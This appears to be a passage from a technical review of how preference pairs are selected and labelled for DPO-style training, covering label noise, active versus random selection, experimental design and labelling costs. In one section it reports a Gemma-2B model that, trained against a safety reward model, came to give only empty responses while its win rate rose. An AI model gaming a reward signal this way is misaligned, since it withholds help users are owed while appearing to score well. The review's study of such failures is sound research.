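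Not all of these contradictions are wrong labels. A reward model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly would contradict a quarter of the labels in a dataset even if every label were right, and in Peng and colleagues' tests no reward model matched more than 65% of human preferences. FsfairX also isn't fully independent of the datasets. Its training data included UltraFeedback, part of which is also in TuluDPO, and this overlap may have made it agree with those labels more often. Djuhera and colleagues compared it with a Skywork reward model and found similar distributions of margins, but two reward models can have similar distributions and still contradict the labels on different pairs.

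The team then built a filtered mixture, UltraMix, from all five datasets. They kept pairs with a well-written prompt and a chosen response that FsfairX scored above the rejected one, and dropped those with the lowest-scoring chosen responses. After testing this version, they added 17,000 maths and code pairs, then 3,000 more for information-seeking and reasoning. The table gives average scores over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and instruction-following:

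| Training data | Pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 0 | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 273,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| With more maths and code | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| With more information-seeking and reasoning | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final mixture beat TuluDPO, the best single dataset, with 30% fewer pairs. It also scored highest on all six other models the team tried. Filtering explains only part of the improvement. On Llama, the first version led TuluDPO by 0.2 points, and nearly all of the final 2.1-point lead came from the additions. The team chose those additions after seeing which benchmarks the first version did badly on, then tested on the same benchmarks, so the lead may be smaller on new tasks.

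Djuhera and colleagues isolated the effect of contradicted labels better in a simpler experiment. They took HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with human labels, and removed the pairs in which FsfairX did not score the chosen response higher. This raised the averages on two groups of benchmarks by 0.3 to 0.5 points for both Llama and Qwen. Keeping only the 40% of pairs with the widest margins lowered all four averages by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The scorer's agreement with the label seems to have been a better guide here than the size of the margin, although the wide-margin rule also left less data. Gains of at most half a point are small for a dataset that supposedly contains so many wrong labels.

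Djuhera and colleagues also found that the chosen responses to better-written prompts tended to have higher rewards. This fits Yeh and Li's finding that many suspect labels come from bad prompts. A developer could filter out such prompts before paying for labels.

### The Alignment Data Map as a label check

Lee and colleagues offer a different test for datasets that rate several responses to each prompt. They treat a prompt's reference-based scores and its ratings as two lists of numbers, $s$ and $y$, and take the cosine similarity between them, $S_{\text{corr}} = s \cdot y \,/\, (\lVert s \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert)$. They call this a correlation score and treat a low value as a sign of bad labels. Their example from UltraFeedback asks who sings "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the film *Overboard* and requests a short answer. The reference is "LaVern Baker":

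| Response | GPT-4's rating | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Cher", followed by an unrelated question and answer | 3.25 | 0.22 |
| "LaVern Baker" | 2.75 | 1.00 |
| "Mr. Featherstone", followed by off-topic questions and answers | 3.00 | 0.08 |
| "Adam Sandler (Confidence: 70%)" | 2.50 | 0.11 |

The ratings are wrong because they rank two incorrect answers above the correct one. A preference pair with "Cher" as chosen and "LaVern Baker" as rejected would teach the model a false answer. The reference-based score finds the right response easily because the question has one short answer, which is the best case for this kind of score.

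The formula understates the disagreement. It gives $3.98/(1.033 \times 5.777)$, or about 0.67, which looks like moderate agreement. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which first subtracts each set's average from its numbers, is about −0.17.

Without that subtraction, $S_{\text{corr}}$ partly measures how spread out the scores are. GPT-4's four ratings are all fairly close to their average of 2.875. If they were exactly equal, the formula would reduce to

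$$S_{\text{corr}} = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the quality and variability on the data map. The ratings have dropped out completely. For this prompt the result is 0.68, almost the same as the actual value. Rearranging GPT-4's four ratings in any order would only move $S_{\text{corr}}$ between 0.62 and 0.74.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose four good responses have similarities of 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74, and ratings of 2.5, 2.75, 3.0 and 3.25. The two rankings are exact opposites, with an ordinary correlation of −1, but $S_{\text{corr}}$ is 0.99.

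Lee and colleagues found most of the low values in the high-variability and low-quality regions of the map, and took this as a sign of labelling problems there. The formula would produce much of that pattern even if the labels were equally reliable everywhere, because $S_{\text{corr}}$ tends to fall as $\sigma$ grows relative to $\mu$. Ordinary correlation would be a better check. With two responses, it is 1 if the score agrees with the label and −1 if it doesn't, as long as neither the scores nor the ratings are tied.

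Their training test used only the 1% of the data with the highest values and the 1% with the lowest. They trained Llama-3-8B on each set, once with UltraFeedback's labels and once with labels from the reference-based scores. These are the win rates against GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Training data | Labels | DPO, MT-Bench | DPO, Evol-Instruct | SimPO, MT-Bench | SimPO, Evol-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
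| None | None | 27.8 | 23.4 | 27.8 | 23.4 |
| Highest 1% | UltraFeedback | 30.3 | 25.5 | 30.0 | 22.9 |
| Highest 1% | Reference-based | 29.4 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 24.5 |
| Lowest 1% | UltraFeedback | 25.6 | 24.3 | 30.9 | 22.7 |
| Lowest 1% | Reference-based | 28.8 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 23.9 |

If the lowest 1% had unusually bad labels, replacing them should help. With DPO, replacing them raised scores by 3.2 points on MT-Bench and 0.5 on Evol-Instruct. With SimPO, it raised the Evol-Instruct score by 1.2 points but lowered the MT-Bench score by 2.8. The model barely changed in any of these runs because there was so little training data, and chance could explain most of the differences. The test also leaves out the other 98% of the data, where a developer would have to decide which labels to trust.

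## Does selection beat a random sample of the same size?

A model trained on a selected subset may beat one trained on the whole dataset even if the selection rule is useless, because training on fewer pairs can help by itself. In Deng and colleagues' experiments with summaries, 2,000 random pairs worked better than the whole dataset. A rule that picks 2,000 pairs is worth using only if it beats that random sample. Two studies from 2026 that made this kind of comparison seem to contradict each other. One found no consistent benefit from a much slower rule, while the other beat random sampling with a sixth of the labels.

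### The random baseline

A random sample is hard to beat partly because it keeps the pool's mix of topics and difficulty. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the training loss on pair $i$, which sets the direction of the model's update. For a random sample $S$ of $n$ pairs from a pool of $N$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} g_i\right] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

On average, a random sample moves the model in the same direction as the whole pool. The random error in that direction shrinks with the square root of the sample size $n$, so four times as many pairs halve it. A selection rule is meant to change the average direction. This helps if the pool contains many wrong labels or uninformative pairs, but selection can also remove whole topics from the training data.

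A fair test gives both methods the same number of labels, uses training settings that suit a dataset of that size, and repeats the random draw. An undertrained random baseline can give selection a large lead, as may have happened in Lee and colleagues' SimPO runs. Selection also takes more computation for the same number of labels. With random sampling, a developer can generate two responses to a prompt and send them straight to a labeller. Selection also requires generating and scoring pairs that are never labelled.

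### How active selection works

Most of the rules in the earlier experiments score the pool once, while active selection rescores it after each batch is labeled. The developer labels a first batch, updates a reward model or the language model on those labels, and uses the new scores to choose the next batch.

If a reward model can't distinguish goldfish poems that follow the rule about the letter g from those that break it, its scores for these poems will be uncertain, so active selection may collect several labels for them. Once the reward model has learned the rule, its uncertainty falls and the labeling budget goes to other prompts. Early mistakes can also compound, because a reward model that has learned a wrong preference then helps to choose its own training data.

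### Random sampling in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (April 2026) compares active and random selection in online DPO. At each training step, the model writes several new responses to a batch of prompts, a rule picks pairs of responses, a judge labels them, and DPO updates the model. The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts from UltraFeedback and from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic-HH. The labels came from three reward models (the small, older DeBERTa, the safety model Beaver-7B, and a Skywork model) or from three sizes of GPT-5.

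The active rule first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, a measure of how unsure the model is about what to write. It estimates entropy from $M$ sampled responses:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(m)} \mid x\big)$$

It then picks the response pairs for those prompts with the widest implicit reward margins. The prompt-selection formula as written is biased towards prompts with long answers, because long responses have lower log-probabilities. The margins are uninformative at first, because every implicit reward is zero before training starts, and they later depend on what the model has already learned.

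These are seven of the 27 combinations of prompts, judge and model, each averaged over three runs. The win rate is against the model before DPO, according to the same judge that supplied the labels. Ability is the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Prompts | Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Ability, random | Ability, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
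| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 96.7 | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5 | 72.0 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.1 | −9.4 |
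| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6 | 61.5 | −9.4 | −9.5 |

Random sampling had a higher win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six that used a GPT-5 judge, where it led by 3 to 19 points. On UltraFeedback with GPT-5 judges, the active runs ended at 49–52%, about level with the model before DPO, while the random runs reached 53–58%. The researchers conclude that active selection gives no consistent gain, and with the strongest judges it did worse.

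Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random sampling. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds rather than 9. Most of the extra time goes on generating and scoring candidates.

The training budget may have favoured random sampling. Each setting had 10,000 training examples, and 625 steps of 64 pairs are enough to use every prompt four times. Random sampling could therefore cover nearly the whole pool, which left little to gain from choosing prompts well. The win rates come from the end of training, so they don't rule out an early lead for active selection.

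### Win-rate gains that hide lost ability

In one run, the win rate rose while the model stopped answering altogether. The model was Gemma-2B, and the judge was Beaver, which scores safety. The researchers tracked 16 of its responses during training:

| Training step | Average length in characters | Empty responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 | 50% |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 | not reported |
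| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 | not reported |
| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 | not reported |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 | over 70% |

The safety model may have preferred empty responses because they can't contain anything harmful. With DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B failed differently. When a user asked what naphthalene does, the trained model replied with a claim about an election.

Active selection prevented some of these failures. On the harmlessness prompts, random sampling lowered Gemma-2B's average ability by 9.6 points with Beaver and 12.4 with DeBERTa, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The standard deviations for random sampling were 14 to 16 points, so each drop probably came from a collapse in one or two of the three runs.

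Active selection did not reliably prevent large losses. Average losses were large, with a similar spread between runs, in six of the 27 combinations with random sampling and three with active selection. One of the three was Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with DeBERTa, where random sampling caused no loss. Active selection led by more than 2 points in win rate only among the six combinations where random sampling had collapsed runs, so its advantage there seems to be stability.

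A strong reward model didn't prevent collapses either. With Skywork labels on UltraFeedback, five of the six combinations of model and selection method lost more than 9 points of ability. None of the GPT-5 runs collapsed, but the researchers also used a lower learning rate with those judges. Stopping training when benchmark accuracy falls would guard against collapses with less computation than a selection rule that takes 20 times as long.

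### ActiveUltraFeedback

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) presents the best case for active selection. The study collected responses to every prompt from 30 open-weight models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. The method uses every prompt once and selects two of its 30 responses for labelling, so random sampling here means choosing those two at random.

To predict rewards, the team put 20 small networks on top of a frozen Skywork reward model with 4 billion parameters. The average of the 20 outputs is the predicted reward $r$, and their standard deviation $\sigma$ measures the uncertainty. The lower and upper bounds on the reward are $r - \beta\sigma$ and $r + \beta\sigma$, where $\beta$ sets the level of caution and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. After each batch of 64 labelled pairs, the networks train on the labels collected so far. The process also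 benefits from earlier preference data, which the Skywork model had already been trained on.

The two new rules look for wide gaps in different ways. These could be the predictions for four goldfish poems, with $\beta$ at 1:

| Poem | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 to 4 |
| C | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| D | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

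DeltaUCB picks the pair with the widest gap that the ranges allow. That is B and C, since B could score as high as 4 and C as low as −2.5, although their predicted gap is only 2. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random score for each poem from its range and takes the poem with the highest, then draws again and takes the one with the lowest. It would pick A as the better poem 75% of the time and D as the worse one 70% of the time, so about half the time it would pair A with D, which have the widest predicted gap. As labels narrow the ranges, both rules increasingly pick the pairs with the widest predicted gaps.

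Qwen3-235B rated each response on four aspects, and the one with the higher average in each pair became the chosen response. The comparison also includes three older active selection rules. InfoMax picks the pair whose winner is most uncertain, while DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on finding the best option by comparing two at a time.

The next table shows how much each method improved an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, in percentage points. The columns for DPO, SimPO and IPO (another variant of DPO) average four benchmarks of maths, instruction-following, truthfulness and chat. The last column shows the gain on RewardBench 2 when the team trained a reward model on the same pairs:

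| Selection rule | Responses annotated per prompt | DPO | IPO | SimPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 12.3 | 16.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback's rule (best of four random responses, and one other) | 4 | 3.6 | 13.5 | 18.1 | 28.7 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 15.1 | 14.8 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-32B as chosen, Qwen3-0.6B as rejected | 0 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 14.5 | 10.0 |
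| InfoMax | 2 | 1.6 | −26.4 | 1.3 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 2 | 2.3 | 12.8 | 10.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 15.8 | 18.1 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 12.6 | 17.5 | 33.9 |

With DPO, both new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, beat random pairs by 4.7 to 8.1 points across four sets of prompts, and repeated runs differed by only about half a point. Much of the lead on UltraFeedback's prompts came from AlpacaEval, but without AlpacaEval, DRTS still led by 4.7 points and DeltaUCB by 3.1.

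The other columns are less favourable. With SimPO, the leads shrink to 1.5 points for DRTS and 0.9 for DeltaUCB, and the standard deviation between SimPO runs was 1.5. Random pairs with SimPO also did better than any selected pairs with DPO, so the choice of training method mattered more than the choice of pairs. For reward models, the lead in the table may be luck. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average gains were 27.7 for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the single random result of 27.8. (The repeats may have used settings tuned for DPO.)

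Here too, chat scores sometimes rose while instruction-following got worse. Random pairs with IPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 41.5 points but lowered strict instruction-following by 9.9. DTS with SimPO raised AlpacaEval by 53.6 points and lowered instruction-following by 14.7. DRTS with SimPO raised AlpacaEval by 51.4 points and lowered instruction-following by only half a point, which is a better argument for DRTS than its average score.

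### The claim about one-sixth of the data

Melikidze and colleagues report that their rules match or beat earlier methods with one-sixth of the data. With DPO on UltraFeedback's prompts, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either new rule gave better results than 60,000 random pairs. This is a harder test than an equal-size comparison, because the random sample had at least six times as many labels.

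Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full UltraFeedback dataset. With IPO and SimPO, random pairs did well only in large numbers, so selection probably reduces the number of labels needed, but its advantage mostly disappears once the dataset is large.

Selection reduces only the number of labels needed, not the number of responses. Choosing 10,000 pairs from 30 responses per prompt means generating 300,000 responses, while 60,000 random pairs need only 120,000. The experiment simulated labeling fewer pairs, since the team generated and rated all the responses in advance to compare many selection rules.

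The uncertainty estimates may not explain much of the result. Always pairing a response from Qwen3-32B with one from Qwen3-0.6B, an idea from the delta learning hypothesis, needed no labels and gave the best DPO average. The three older active rules all did worse than random pairs with DPO. Judge ratings suggest that the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses accounts for these differences. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average gap was 2.8 for DRTS, 1.0 for random pairs and 0.3 for DTS. Using a fixed reward model to pick the pairs with the widest gaps might have worked as well as DRTS, but the comparison doesn't include this method.

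Since an LLM labelled the pairs, the experiment can't show how many human labels the rules would save. People would probably agree with most labels on such unequal pairs. The judge, Qwen3-235B, was also one of the 30 models that supplied responses, so it may have favored some of the chosen responses because they were its own.

### Choosing pairs by experimental design

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) treats the choice of pairs as a problem in experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with which measurements to make. Its method doesn't use predicted rewards. It chooses all the pairs before any are labelled, so it isn't active selection. This suits developers who send data to labellers in one large batch.

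For each candidate pair $e$, let $g(e)$ be the gradient of its implicit reward margin with respect to the model's parameters. It shows which changes to the model a label on that pair could inform. Two nearly identical responses have a gradient close to zero, so comparing them is nearly worthless. A design $D$ gives each candidate pair a probability of selection, and the best design minimises

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big), \qquad \Sigma_D = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim D}\big[g(e)\,g(e)^\top\big]$$

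The matrix $\Sigma_D$ describes how well the selected pairs cover the possible changes to the model. The Fisher information $I$ describes how much each change affects the model's output. The dagger marks a generalised inverse, and the trace $\operatorname{tr}$ sums the diagonal entries.

A small example shows what the criterion does. Suppose that labels can teach the model only about following rules and about tone, that each pair informs one of these, and that $I$ gives them weights of 9 and 1. If a share $w$ of the labels goes to rules, the criterion is

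$$\frac{9}{w} + \frac{1}{1-w}$$

The criterion is 20 with an even split and reaches its minimum of 16 at $w = 3/4$. If every label went to rules, the criterion would be infinite, because the model would learn nothing about tone.

Han and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the gap between the trained model and the best possible one is at most a constant times this criterion divided by the number of labels. They also prove a lower bound of the same form. In the example, the best design would therefore need 20% fewer labels than an even split to give the same guarantee. The proofs assume that the model can represent the ideal solution exactly, which may be only roughly true of a real language model.

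In simulations that matched the theory, the design beat uniform random sampling, especially with few labels. The team then trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews using only 175 pairs. In one test, the design chose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two responses. In the other, it chose one of the 28 possible pairs from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. Both times, the design gave a better trade-off between positive sentiment and drift from the starting model.

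The baselines in these two tests were the first 175 prompts and the first two responses. This is close to random selection, because Han and colleagues drew fresh prompts and responses for each of the 30 or 80 repeats. The result is good evidence for selection with very small budgets, but it comes from a 2019 model and a reward that measures only sentiment.

Their test on Anthropic-HH is weaker. Their method selected 50% or 60% of the 160,800 training pairs for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting responses more often than the baseline's. But the baseline was trained on roughly the first half of the dataset in its original order, rather than on a random sample. Since the dataset combines helpfulness and harmlessness data, its first half may have a different mix from a random half. Both models also started from a model fine-tuned on the chosen responses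 in the whole training set, so every label had influenced the model before selection began.

### Choosing prompts before generating responses

DOTA, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, is designed to avoid generating responses to prompts that it won't use. It groups prompts that are expected to produce preference pairs of similar value. The model answers a few prompts from each selected group, a reward model labels the responses, and DOTA scores the pairs. It then favors groups with high average scores and adds a bonus for groups it has rarely sampled.

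The score, called preference perplexity, needs only the model in training:

$$\text{PFP} = \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

It is high when the model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Zhang and colleagues derive it from the DPO gradient. When the model is still close to its reference, the sigmoid factor in the gradient is about one half for every pair, which leaves

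$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\big]$$

The paper concludes that pairs with a high score also have large gradients. This doesn't follow, because the bracketed term can be large while its gradient is small, or the reverse. The score may still work in practice, but it is biased towards pairs in which the chosen response is longer, because longer responses have lower log-probabilities.

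Across 13 tasks and three models with up to 8 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues report using a third of the computation needed to train on all the prompts, with comparable results. They also report 2% higher accuracy than the best earlier selection methods, with half the computation. The threefold saving is relative to the full dataset, so it doesn't show how well a random sample of the same size would do. The saving is also in computation, with a reward model as the labeller, so it isn't direct evidence about human labels.

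### Why the results disagree

Pool diversity probably explains a large part of the disagreement between *Random Is Hard to Beat* and ActiveUltraFeedback. Melikidze and colleagues ran DRTS with smaller sets of response models and trained with DPO:

| Models supplying responses | Average gain |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 11.2 |
| Five largest and five smallest | 9.0 |
| 15 smallest | 7.3 |
| 15 largest | 1.7 |

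When the pool contained responses from only the 15 largest models, DRTS gained less than random pairs from the full pool, which gained 4.6, because the restricted pool lacked clearly worse responses to use as the rejected ones. A pool of responses from one model, as in online DPO, is likely to lack them too.

But selection can work on a model's own responses if the scorer is good. Deng and colleagues beat random selection on such responses by choosing the pairs with the widest margins under an external reward model. The rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* also selects for wide margins, but calculates them from the implicit rewards of the small model being trained. It also discards prompts, whereas ActiveUltraFeedback keeps them all. The quality of the scorer and the loss of prompts could both have hurt the rule's results.

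The studies' findings about uncertainty agree more than their headline claims do. With DPO, InfoMax did worse than random pairs even when it could choose among 30 models' responses, so a diverse pool isn't enough to make every active selection rule beat random selection.

Budget is a weaker explanation. Han and colleagues' results with 175 pairs and the SimPO results in ActiveUltraFeedback both fit the idea that selection matters most when labels are scarce. But with DPO, DRTS still beat random pairs by a large margin at 60,000 pairs, several times the number of prompts in the online experiments. Running DRTS on responses from one model and comparing it with random pairs from the same responses would separate the effect of the response pool from the effect of the selection rule.

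## How much labelling money does selection save?

Lee and colleagues support their claim about annotation costs with two prices, $0.67 for a human preference label and $0.005 for scoring an item against a GPT-4o reference answer. At these prices, labelling a selected third of the data costs about a third as much as labelling all of it. The saving is smaller compared with labelling a random sample, and a developer who trusts a model to write the labels can save more without selecting any data.

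### The estimate from two prices

The UltraFeedback experiments used 19,579 prompts, and a human label for each would cost about $13,120. Scoring all the prompts and labelling only 33% of them would cost about $4,430 ($98 for scoring and about $4,330 for labels), so selection seems to save about $8,690. This saving is hypothetical because Lee and colleagues bought no labels.

The $0.67 figure is also an estimate, from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares training on AI labels with training on human ones. The researchers took Google Cloud's list price for human classification work, about $0.11 per 50 words, and scaled it to 304 words, the average length of a Reddit post with two summaries. The estimate excludes the cost of training annotators and the higher rates that experts charge.

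An UltraFeedback item has four responses, and many of them are longer than a summary. If an annotator had to read 1,000 words per item, each item would cost $2.20 at the same rate. The actual cost could therefore be several times higher, with or without selection.

### The saving compared with a random sample

A developer who can't afford to label everything could label a random sample instead. Suppose that labelling a selected fraction $f$ of the pool gives a model of some quality, and that a random fraction $f_r$ would give an equally good one. With a label price of $c_L$ and a scoring price of $c_S$, the saving per item in the pool is

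$$(f_r - f)\,c_L - c_S$$

The headline estimate sets $f_r$ to 1, which assumes that only the full dataset could match the selected third. If a random half of the pool would match it, selection saves $(0.50 - 0.33) \times 0.67 - 0.005$, or about $0.109 per item. The saving for the whole pool is then $2,130, a quarter of the headline figure. If a random third would match it, selection loses the $98 spent on scoring.

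Selection pays for itself once it avoids 147 of 19,579 human labels, because scoring costs so much less than human labelling. The amount saved depends almost entirely on $f_r$, which Lee and colleagues did not measure. They tested several amounts of data from each region of their map, but random selection only at 33%.

Their repeated DPO runs allow a rough estimate. On AlpacaEval, the selected third closed about three quarters of the gap between a random third and the full dataset. If scores rise linearly with the number of prompts between those two points, a random sample would need about 83% of the prompts to match the selected third, and selection would save about $6,400. Scores usually rise faster at first and then level off, which would make the saving smaller. On Evol-Instruct, the selected third did no better than the random one, so selection would lose about $98. The saving therefore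 depends on which abilities matter to the developer.

### Costs that the formula leaves out

Selection needs responses to every prompt in the pool, and random sampling only to the sampled ones. If generating the responses to one prompt costs $g$, the saving per item becomes

$$(f_r - f)\,c_L - c_S - (1 - f_r)\,g$$

Small models generate responses cheaply. *Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) mostly used a 7-billion-parameter model, and generating two responses to each of 10,000 prompts took one to two hours on four GPUs. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that costs less than a fifth of a cent per prompt.

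Selection costs more when a method needs many responses per prompt. In Melikidze and colleagues' DPO experiments, 10,000 selected pairs did at least as well as 60,000 random ones, but selection required 180,000 more responses. At half a cent each, those responses would cost $900. Labelling the other 50,000 pairs would cost $33,500 at the human price of $0.67 per label, so selection would save a lot of money. With AI labels at one cent each, it would cost $500, and selection would lose money even before the cost of scoring.

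Finding out whether selection works costs money too. To estimate $f_r$, a developer has to label random samples of several sizes and train a model on each. Even 2,000 random labels cost $1,340, more than half of the $2,130 saving in the example above. The developer can still train on those labels, but a one-off project may be too small to justify the test.

### Recent label prices

Lambert puts the price of a human preference at about $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. He puts AI feedback at less than $0.01. This table applies the first formula to the same 19,579 items, with $0.005 for scoring and a selected third that matches a random half:

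| Price of a label | Saving from selection | Labels selection must avoid to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 (AI) | −$65 | 50% of the pool |
| $0.67 | $2,130 | 0.75% |
| $1 | $3,230 | 0.5% |
| $10 | $33,190 | 0.05% |

Selection is most valuable for expensive labels, such as those that need a doctor or a lawyer. For ordinary AI labels, scoring costs half as much as labelling, so selection saves little.

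AI labels are also getting cheaper. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated $0.06 per label in 2023, based on two GPT-4 calls, one for each order of the responses. Lambert's figure is at most $0.01, and he expects the price for a given level of performance to keep falling while human labour costs stay roughly constant.

The cheapest AI labels may be too inaccurate to justify the saving. In *HRLAIF* (2024), human labels cost 6.3 yuan (about $0.90) per pair with three annotators. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled nine responses to a prompt for 0.32 yuan, but its labels for maths problems were only 56% accurate. A multi-stage procedure raised that accuracy to 80% and the cost to just 0.35 yuan.

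### Letting the scorer label everything

A scorer that can rank two responses can also label them. AI labels for all 19,579 items would cost about $1,170 at the 2023 estimate and less than $200 at Lambert's price, compared with $4,430 for selection with human labels. Dr. SoW also avoids buying new labels, as does pairing a large model's response with a small model's. So a developer who selects pairs for human labelling needs a reason to think that people will add something these methods don't.

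Lee and colleagues' results give some support for using the scorer's labels. They trained two models on the pairs in Preference-Dissection where the reference-based score contradicted the human label, one with the human labels and the other with the labels reversed to match the scores. The model trained on human labels had a win rate of 28.1 on MT-Bench and 23.6 on Evol-Instruct, compared with 31.9 and 25.7 for the model trained on the scorer's labels. However, GPT-4o both wrote the references and evaluated the models, which may have favoured the scorer's labels.

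*RLAIF vs. RLHF* provides better evidence because people evaluated the final models. The researchers trained reward models on either human labels or labels from Google's PaLM 2, then used them for reinforcement learning. Accuracy is the share of held-out human preferences that the reward model predicted. The results for the first two tasks are win rates against the model before reinforcement learning, and the last is the share of responses rated harmless:

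| Task | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, AI labels | Result, human labels | Result, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

The AI labels predicted human preferences less well than human labels did, but people liked the models trained on AI labels about as much, and one of those models was more harmless. Correcting for length did not change these results. For these tasks, a developer would have saved far more money by replacing human labels than by selecting which ones to buy.

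The main argument for keeping human labels is that they are less biased. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has a lot of noise but little bias, and only noise averages out over many labels. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two responses, and an AI judge overstates the figure by 8 percentage points. For $100, the developer can buy 10,000 AI labels or 100 human labels at $1 each. The AI estimate will be about 8 points too high, and buying more AI labels won't fix that. The human estimate will have a typical random error of 5 points, which would fall to 1.6 points if the developer spent $1,000.

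A scorer's mistakes also have different consequences in selection and labelling. Selecting a poor pair wastes one label, but if the scorer labels a pair wrongly, the model trains on the mistake, and the scorer will probably repeat it on similar pairs.

### Spread Preference Annotation

Kim and colleagues started with a small set of labelled pairs and let the model label the rest. They took 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, about 3.3% of the dataset, and trained a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model on them with DPO. In each of three further rounds, the model generated two responses to each new prompt, and the one with the higher implicit reward became the chosen response. They then trained the model on these pairs. The rounds used 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts.

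To limit the damage from wrong labels, the method treats the 10% of pairs with the least certain labels as only 90% likely to be right. The model in training might simply agree with its own earlier mistakes, so the certainty comes from an extrapolated model. This takes the change from the previous round's model to the current one and extends it a little further:

$$h_{\text{extrapolated}} = (1+\lambda)\,h_\theta - \lambda\,h_{\text{ref}}$$

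Here $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the raw token scores from the current and previous models, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the extra step.

| Training | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | AlpacaEval, plain | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 7.6 | 4.7 | 6.34 |
| DPO on the 2,000 labelled pairs | 9.0 | 7.7 | 6.81 |
| DPO on all of UltraFeedback | 11.8 | 10.0 | 6.87 |
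| Three rounds, labels from an LLM judge | 9.3 | 9.2 | 6.67 |
| Three rounds, labels from the reward model PairRM | 11.9 | 9.5 | 6.98 |
| Spread Preference Annotation | 15.4 | 21.1 | 6.94 |

GPT-4 wrote UltraFeedback's labels, although Kim and colleagues describe them as human. If people had written them at $0.67 each, 2,000 labels would have cost $1,340 and all 60,000 about $40,200. The experiment doesn't show that 2,000 labels from people, who disagree with each other more, would work as well.

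Not all of the lead over the full dataset comes from spreading labels efficiently, because the full-dataset model trained on other models' responses, while the new method used three rounds of on-policy responses. The comparison with PairRM is fairer because the PairRM version also used on-policy responses. When Kim and colleagues repeated the second round from the same starting model, without the correction for uncertain labels, self-labelling scored 15.1 after correction for length and PairRM scored 13.6. This 1.5-point lead could be due to chance, since the method's score after two rounds ranged from 13.8 to 16.4 with different sets of 2,000 starting labels.

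Much of the plain win rate comes from longer answers. After two rounds, the model's answers averaged 2,749 characters, up from 901 before preference training. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method had a plain win rate of 34.8, compared with 25.4 for ordinary DPO, but its length-corrected rate was only 25.0, compared with 24.2.

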